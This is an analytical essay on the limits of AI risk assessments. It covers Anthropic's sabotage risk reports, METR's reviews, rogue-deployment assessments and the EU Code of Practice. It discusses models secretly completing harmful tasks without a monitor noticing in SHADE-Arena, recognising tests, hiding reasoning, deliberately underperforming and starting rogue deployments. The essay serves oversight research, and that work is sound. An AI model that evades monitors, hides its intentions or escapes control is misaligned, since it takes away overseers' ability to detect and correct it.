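The first claim would no longer hold for a stronger model that could work reliably for hours, and the second would no longer hold for one that had learned to conceal what it was doing. The third is about goals, so it could remain true of a much stronger model, but Anthropic would need new evidence for it. The company trusts its tests of Opus 4's goals partly because it thinks the model is too clumsy to fake the results.

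The first claim was out of date within four months, when Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 described the new model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours.

The second claim depends on what a monitor can read. In SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests, a model does an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful one, and a monitor rates how suspicious the model looks. Opus 4 never completed the harmful task undetected when the monitor could read its extended reasoning, but did so 26% of the time when the model had private notes.

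In a closing section called "scope of applicability", Anthropic warned that "many findings could render it inapplicable to a near-future model". The section listed 13 claims that the report's conclusion relied on, with examples of what might undermine each. The table below gives seven of them, and its last column is about whether a control evaluation would also need the claim to hold.

| What Anthropic relied on | What might undermine it | Needed for a control evaluation? |
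|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited the alignment of any widely used new model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model | No, because the evaluators assume the model is hostile |
| The model has no new abilities that would defeat the audit | A gain in reasoning worth at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025 | Yes, as a limit on the capability gap |
| Tests of sabotage skill are sensitive enough | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 | Yes |
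| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into a risky use | Yes |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all of one such job and no expert routinely checks it in depth | Yes |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that one does | Only if the result covers outside customers |
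| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or a gain worth five times the computing power | Yes |

These conditions are much more specific than anything in the control safety case for the leak example, which left its expiry undefined. Someone at Anthropic could check most of them within a day. Anthropic says that breaking one would "potentially" undermine a claim unless further investigation, which the company itself conducts, settled the matter, so a broken condition does not automatically void the conclusion.

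Some of the limits are also loose. Without private notes or extended reasoning, Opus 4 completed the harmful task undetected in 17% of SHADE-Arena runs, so it failed in 83%. To halve that failure rate, a model would have to succeed more than 58% of the time. A model could therefore succeed three times as often as Opus 4 without reaching the limit.

Anthropic measures the fivefold limit on training relative to the previous model that the report covers. If one successor had four times as much reinforcement learning as Opus 4, and the next had four times as much again, both would pass, although the second would have 16 times as much as Opus 4. The three-month limit would probably rule out the second model, because Anthropic measures that limit from Opus 4. Developers who copy this list should measure every limit from the model they tested.

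The example for monitoring specifies a number of staff but no level of coverage. At the time, an AI supervisor checked 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced for most employees, and each check also covered the rest of the session. If Anthropic had cut that share to 1%, at least 25 people might still have had some visibility, in which case the example would not have applied.

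Anthropic checked all 13 conditions for Claude Opus 4.1, a modest upgrade, and found that the report covered it. For six of the conditions, Anthropic wrote only that the release changed nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell outside its scope because both recognised tests more often and Sonnet was also more capable. Anthropic had released both before it finalised the report, so its newest models were already out of scope when the report was published.

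### METR's review and its checklist

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low and would also be low for other models within the stated scope. METR had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and other internal material.

METR complained that Anthropic had not specified which tasks it was ruling out. The second claim concerns "complex" tasks, but an outsider can't tell whether a task is complex enough to count. METR suggested stating the task length at which the model would fail to hide its reasoning. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of some routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models. An operational design domain that excluded "heavy" rain without giving a rate in millimetres per hour would have the same fault.

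A limit in hours should also include how much computing the model may use. METR thought Opus 4 could plausibly do hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive set-up, such as one that ran each task 1,000 times and took a vote.

METR's other main doubt concerned models that recognise tests. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would need to write out its reasoning to deceive its testers, and that this would give it away. METR replied that the model might be able to notice a test without writing anything, in which case Anthropic's argument, which covered only complex tasks, would not apply. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out, but was less worried about the possibility because of the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

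METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Three of the assumptions show the range:

- METR knows of every surprising affordance or innovation that would substantially affect the dangerous capabilities in question. One example is a scratchpad that many copies of the model share.
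- The model doesn't do an especially large amount of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. If it did, it might be able to work out a complicated plan without writing anything.
- METR can read the model's raw reasoning and not just a summary.

These assumptions would suit a control evaluation with hardly any changes.

Filling in the checklist led Anthropic to correct one of its answers. It first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

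METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. It sensibly asked the company to let its own employees read them, since a colleague may notice an error that no outsider could. It also interviewed one employee who had not seen the answers and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, and METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic could have published a plain yes or no for most of the ten questions without revealing much about how it trains its models.

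### A new report for each stronger model

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Comparing two models is easier than judging an absolute level of capability. Anthropic also accepted that it would have to write reports often, since each new frontier model is usually more capable than the last.

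Anthropic carried most of the 13 conditions over to the new report, but dropped one and added one about the safeguards. It also wrote that a SHADE-Arena score above 60% would clearly be a reason for concern. It kept the allowance of three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. A fixed unit makes sense when the pace changes. If progress has since doubled in speed, a developer will use up the allowance in six weeks.

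METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report and withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones because of Anthropic's revisions. In its review of the second version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It only "mostly" agreed that the risk would be low for other models within the scope, because it wanted the dropped condition restored.

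The condition was that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model better opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. Anthropic may have dropped the condition because it was becoming hard to defend, since the same report expected some other frontier developers to make substantial use of Opus 4.6. If so, Anthropic would have done better to keep the condition and admit that it might fail, because a list of conditions is much less useful if the developer can delete one when it becomes inconvenient.

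The new 60% limit also had a problem. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological faults and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. The error was on the safe side this time, but a limit expressed as a test score is unreliable when the test is faulty.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests, and it knew of some milder misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It was therefore uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

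METR's second major objection was to how Anthropic had established what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom believed that the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR, five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR wanted tests that could put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and falsifiable predictions.

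METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its agreement if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A developer can't have that evidence on the day it releases a model, and the absence of known incidents turned out to be weaker evidence than it looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the January break-in, which the company found only in August, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was still accurate, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it in March.

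Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is dated 7 April, eight weeks after the first version of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. It said it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks to keep them low.

Anthropic had also published a broader report in February on catastrophic risks from its AI systems. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also noted that both the section and the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not Mythos Preview. This limit is simple, but it assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale. A model that is worse at programming but better at concealment would count as weaker on many scales and still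 be more dangerous.

### A coverage date

Anthropic's next company-wide report, released on 14 August 2026, covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Because the report is tied to a date, it includes models that Anthropic has not released. One of them, "Model 2", is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and the company plans to use it only internally. If Anthropic wrote reports only for public releases, it might never have written one about Model 2, even though an internal model could be well placed to sabotage the company's research.

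The report also shows how hard it can be to measure the distance between two models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) notes that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, which he equates with about a month of progress. That is comfortably within an allowance of three months. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, which is more relevant to sabotage of research, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. It is much harder to tell whether that gap is within the allowance.

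Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments alone still supported "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents gave Anthropic a reason to be less confident in its understanding of its models.

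Anthropic found the first of its own incidents on 24 July, nine days after the coverage date, although the incidents had happened months earlier. A coverage date fixes the period a report describes, but later discoveries can still change what is known about that period. The Next Web gives another example. Anthropic began deploying models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on the contractors' chats until April 2026. The company wrote its February reports during that gap. A dated conclusion should include both the day it describes and the day evidence collection stopped.

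Verbal ratings also make it hard to see how close the risk is to the highest level Anthropic will accept. The rating was "very low" in October 2025, in February 2026 and again in April, when Anthropic acknowledged that the risk had risen. Someone who followed only the rating would have noticed no change until August. Without a figure for either the risk or the limit, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the safety margin.

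Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes it easier to see where control would matter. It splits the risk from each kind of misalignment into the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm the company fails to prevent. A control evaluation estimates something close to the last of these. If there is a 1% chance that a model is hostile, and the safeguards stop 90% of the resulting harm, the remaining risk is a thousandth of the harm such a model would do without them. If the safeguards are half as effective against a stronger model, stopping only 45% of the harm, the remaining risk is 5.5 times as large.

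A control evaluation assumes what Anthropic calls pervasive misalignment, in which a model has harmful aims across a broad range of situations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that this exists undetected in its models. If it does, the company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. thezvi thinks even this is too optimistic, because undetected misalignment has already got past the measures meant to find it. Whichever estimate is right, the "low" risk rating rests mainly on evidence that the models don't have harmful aims, so it can't be used as a control result.

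Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs these reports, also changed between the two, with a new version taking effect on 8 July. Anthropic lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. thezvi argues that a company should meet a high bar before it loosens a threshold, especially when a model is about to cross it. A developer who publishes a limit for a control result could handle such changes by keeping the old limit for the old result and applying a new limit only to new tests.

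Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the main section for METR. Their review came out on 20 October, more than three months after the coverage date. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the company's check.

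The delay is a problem in itself. By 9 September, eight weeks after the coverage date, Anthropic was publishing test results for Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to one of the two main models in the August report. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in November, it limited its verdict to the "July 15th models". Readers had to work out how far that verdict applied to the models in use in November.

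The table shows how soon each report fell behind.

| Report | Models it covers | First sign of a newer model outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 26 October 2025 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and similar models | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, released before the report was final |
| Opus 4.6, 11 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and similar models | A separate report on Mythos Preview, 8 weeks later |
| Company-wide, 14 August 2026 | Models that existed on 15 July, including Model 2 | Test results for Mythos 5.1, 8 weeks after the coverage date, unless that model already existed by then |

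SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the interval between reports as three to six months. If a new model appears every eight weeks, a report that is replaced after six months will not cover the newest model for about two-thirds of that time. Anthropic could shorten this gap by publishing with each new model the same line-by-line comparison it made for Opus 4.1.

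### Four companies in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets a different kind of limit. It assesses AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

METR asked whether these agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means (the harmful actions the agents are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down.

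A control evaluation would need the same evidence about means and opportunity, but the Frontier Risk Report covers a whole company, where several models may share tools, monitors and computing power. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of public releases, so a company can't postpone an assessment by not releasing its best model.

METR forecast that rogue deployments would soon become harder to shut down, and so predicted that its own conclusion would weaken. Such a prediction is unusual and very useful, because readers can learn from it which half of the conclusion to stop relying on first. The part about small rogue deployments will probably remain true for as long as agents keep improving, unless companies strengthen their safeguards, but the part about how weak those deployments are will not. A control result could include a similar forecast, for example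 that the safeguards will probably stop working against models about six months ahead of the one tested.

The forecast had no expiry date, however. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, at least half a year after the window closed. Since METR expected substantial change within months, the reassuring part of its conclusion might well become outdated before anyone replaced it.

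### What voluntary access leaves out

METR can assess a company from the inside only if the company agrees. METR is unusually open about the consequences and states that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Each company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the release of its non-public information. All four stayed, but if a fifth had taken part, seen an unwelcome draft and withdrawn, readers could not have learned of it from the report. So the report can show what METR found at the companies that stayed, but not whether they were typical of all the companies that began the exercise.

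Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and it calls this judgement subjective. It was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a reader can't tell whether one of the four was much less safe than the others.

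METR stands by its conclusions, and it worked under better terms than before. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report that same month. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto in October because METR had agreed to their review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, but they expect different terms in future.

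When an evaluator gets deeper access to a company's data, the public can end up with less evidence to examine. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

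Redaction particularly affects statements about the limits of a conclusion. Suppose a reviewer concludes that a risk is low because an internal measurement is below 40. If the company redacts the measurement and the number, the public learns that the risk is low but not that the conclusion would no longer hold if the measurement reached 40. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. A company that must keep a condition secret could at least tell the reviewer to announce when the condition no longer holds.

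### Limits by model, by date and by company

Each kind of limit misses something.

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model: "Opus 4 and similar models" | A new or heavily retrained model | The same model with more tools, more copies or less monitoring |
| Date: "as of 15 July" | Every model, tool and safeguard in use that day, including unreleased models | Anything that changes the next morning |
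| Company: "AI agents inside these four developers" | Models that share monitors, staff and infrastructure | Differences between teams, and use by outside customers |

The easiest limit to apply is one that names the models covered, because the model's name appears in every log. On its own, this limit suits a claim that a model is too weak to do harm better than a control result, which depends just as much on what surrounds the model. Anthropic's conditions about monitoring, human review and outside users partly make up for this and bring the limit closer to an operating domain.

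A date is the most honest limit a report can give when conditions change faster than anyone can track them, but readers then have to guess how much has changed since. If a developer changes one relevant condition every two weeks on average, and the changes come independently, the chance that nothing has changed after eight weeks is about 2% (e⁻⁴). Most of those changes will be harmless, so the report also needs to list the kinds of change that would matter.

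Defining a risk report's scope by company suits harms that several models could cause together. It is also harder to game, because a model stays in scope even if the company renames it or doesn't release it. However, one careless team can have much worse monitoring than the rest of the company, as the uneven coverage at OpenAI showed, and a verdict that averages over the whole company may hide this.

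A control evaluation could combine all these limits. Its conclusion might read: "This result covers Model A, as our software teams used and monitored it on 15 July. It lapses on 15 October, or earlier if we release a stronger model to those teams or any listed condition fails." The company would choose the three-month period based on how fast its models, tools and safeguards had been changing.

The remaining weakness is that the developer decides whether a condition has failed. Anthropic judged for itself that Opus 4.1 was within the scope of the pilot report, and METR agreed after seeing redacted details. That decision was easy because Opus 4.1 was a modest upgrade and the answer had few consequences. In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy gave the pilot report no binding role, so the company could declare Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 out of scope without having to withdraw either. A developer whose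 right to keep using a model depended on the answer would have a strong reason to interpret the conditions in its own favor.

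## European rules on when a risk assessment must be redone

In the European Union, a developer that decides its risk assessment still holds may have to defend that decision to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which come from a model's exceptional abilities and could spread widely. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet this duty. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every such developer must consider, including humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer could offer a control evaluation as evidence about that risk, although the chapter doesn't use the term.

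### Legal force

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, though following the Code is not conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign must still comply, and according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission draws on the Code when it judges their alternative ways of complying.

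The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

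### What a Model Report contains

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. It describes the model, its versions and its expected uses, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. It gives the results of the risk analysis and the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also covers the safeguards and their limitations, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the signatory's plans for the model over the next six months.

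The developer must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. This list is a legal counterpart to the one in Anthropic's risk reports, and it comes fairly close to a declared validity envelope.

Samwald and colleagues don't specify how precise the conditions must be. One developer could write "the model becomes materially more capable" and another "any internal agent can open a connection outside the company network". Both are foreseeable conditions, but only the second would let an engineer check at any given time whether the justification still holds.

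### Five triggers and the limits they correspond to

A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds, and the table compares them with the candidate limits for a control evaluation.

| Ground for an update | Corresponding limit | What the Code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
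| A condition listed in the report has occurred | Any limit the developer chose to list | Which limits to list, and at what values |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per task | Capability gap and affordances | How large a change is material |
| The model's use or its integration into AI systems changes materially | Task types, and perhaps deployment scale | Whether more copies doing the same work count |
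| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | None in particular, since an incident may show that any limit has failed | Which limit to re-examine |
| Developments undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations, or evaluation methods improve materially | The point at which capability growth defeats the method | How anyone would recognise that point |

Deployment scale is the condition these rules cover least. The Code lists the number of users and the ability to run many copies as sources of risk, but it does not list growth in either as a trigger. The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, unless their capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged. A company that went from 20 copies of an agent to 2,000 could claim this exemption, although its control result might no longer cover the deployment.

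The examples also omit weaker safeguards. A company could halve the share of agent activity it monitors without changing the model or its tasks. The general test would still apply, and the Code does mention weaker safeguards as a reason to reassess the company's overall safety framework. But a control result depends so heavily on the safeguards that weakening them should be a separate trigger for redoing the risk assessment.

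### External validity and safety margins

An evaluation has external validity if its results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The Code requires external validity and suggests that developers show it by documenting the test environment, how that environment differs from real use, and how varied it is. A developer who wrote "the test agents had no shared memory, but the deployed agents do" would be recording part of a validity envelope. However, the Code sets no limit on how large such differences may be.

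It also requires evaluators to give the model the tools it is expected to have when it is used, and to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. If the case for accepting a risk depends on particular safeguards, evaluators must test them under adversarial pressure and consider how likely they are to become less effective.

Samwald and colleagues come close to grading one kind of attacker the way security certification does. Developers must state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, and the glossary describes outside criminals as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The glossary also lists AI models as possible insider threats but does not specify their level of skill, which a control evaluation needs.

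Developers must also include a safety margin when they decide that a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that are bypassed or disabled. If a developer accepts a 1% risk and thinks these factors could multiply the measured risk by 1.5, 2 and 1.5, the real risk could be 4.5 times the measured one, so the measured risk should be no more than about 0.22%. The Code requires details of the margin but no figure, so a developer could describe it in words that don't let anyone check whether a later change stays within it.

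### Models judged similarly safe

A developer can skip part of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, judged separately for each risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

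- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards would foreseeably increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies for one risk doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. It is exempt from the six-monthly updates only if it qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

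The Code treats the same model with different tools or safeguards as a different version, and compares one version with another. For control, this is better than relying on the model's name, because it includes much of what surrounds the model. The benchmark condition is weaker, since a model could score the same as another on a quick test but be much better at hiding what it does. For a control result, the developer should also compare how often each model's own attacks get past the safeguards.

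### An agent gains network access and memory

Suppose a company sells a model in the EU and also uses it in an internal coding agent. In its Model Report, the company accepts the risk of losing control partly because the agent is offline and keeps no memory between sessions. Engineers then connect the agent to the internet and give it permanent memory.

The duty to update almost certainly applies. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a relevant change, and its definition of "use" includes the developer's own use. The company would have a better argument for not updating the report if it had already assessed customers' agents with internet access and memory, and had never relied on isolation. Even then, an internal agent may be able to reach training code or unreleased models that customers' agents cannot.

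The company makes the first decision. Under the Code, it would normally make senior managers in research or product development responsible for managing the risk and have an executive without such duties monitor how they do it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes this division as the part of the Code's responsibility rules that most needs clarification. The AI Office can challenge the company's decision, but only if it learns of the change. The engineers who connected the agent may not know that a report depended on the agent being offline.

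If the company also offered the new version to customers in the EU, it would have to finish the new assessment and update the report first. For a purely internal change, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the company spends 20 business days on evaluations, five on internal approval and the five it is allowed for sending the report, the AI Office would receive the report six weeks after that Monday. By then, at 50,000 tasks a month, the agent would have done about 70,000 tasks.

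The company may use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify whether the old finding still counts during the new assessment. The Code sets much firmer deadlines after serious harm. If the agent contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company would normally have to report it within five days of learning that the model was involved.

The rules are less clear for a model that the company never sells, like Anthropic's Model 2, because the Code ties the first Model Report to placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

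### How this differs from an operating domain

An ODD and a Model Report both set limits in advance, but they treat unforeseen changes differently. If the ODD for a control result states "memory: none", the result lapses as soon as somebody connects a memory, even if nobody foresaw the danger. A Model Report lists events that would end its justification. If the developer didn't list the addition of memory, the justification stands until somebody decides that the change is material.

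The Code also doesn't require developers to state the conditions under which each evaluation's conclusion holds. A Model Report justifies an overall judgement that may rest on dozens of tests, so one control result could stop being valid while other evidence still supports the judgement. That is reasonable for a decision about the whole model, but an engineer checking whether the tested safeguards still suffice would have to work it out from the details.

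A driverless car has to stop safely when it leaves its domain, whereas a developer has to reassess the risk and update a document when one of its stated conditions fails. The developer has to restrict or withdraw the model only if it can't otherwise make the risk acceptable.

### Whether regulators should require a declared domain

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, wants the next revision of the Code to include a public list of the points at which developers make judgement calls. The regulator would own the list, and developers would have to place their decisions on it. For example, OpenAI counts a model's refusals as successes when testing it for dangerous abilities. This errs towards overstating what the model can do, which is defensible, but she objects that OpenAI's document presents the choice no differently from a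 technical one. A decision to treat all software work as one type of task would also belong on such a list.

She doesn't propose an ODD, and she thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. But an ODD would suit her approach, because the regulator could set the headings and leave the values to developers, as the driving standards do. Another reason for common headings is GovAI's finding that developers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

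No named critic appears to have argued against mandatory declarations of this kind, perhaps because nobody has formally proposed them. There are still serious objections, and the first is the staff time needed for testing. Suppose a company has 40 internal agent set-ups and each changes in some listed way every two weeks, or 20 changes a week in total. If every change required 20 days of one tester's time, the company would need 80 testers. If only one change in 20 crossed a declared limit, it would need four. The limits therefore have to be loose enough that routine changes don't cross them, and the Code's principle of proportionality supports this.

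Stricter rules might also discourage companies from signing a voluntary code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in 2025 that the safety chapter already went far beyond industry practice and that its benefits depended on wide adoption.

False precision is a harder problem, because a rule that the red team must lead the model by 100 Elo points would look exact even if the measurement could be off by 150. A developer might also treat a declared number as permission to go right up to it and ignore dangers that nobody had listed. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping the Code's general duty to update alongside any declared limits. For capability, they would do better to accept a rough statement and an early expiry date than to demand a figure nobody can measure.

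The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards. A company could declare its limits to the regulator in the same way, which makes the worry about disclosing weak points easier to address. But publishing less would make it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes, so companies should still publish limits such as the date, the tools and the types of task.

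Even confidential declarations are useful only if somebody checks them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A small unit could check from a company's records whether an agent had internet access on a given day, but it would need far more time to establish whether the company had reasonable grounds to believe that its justification was materially undermined.
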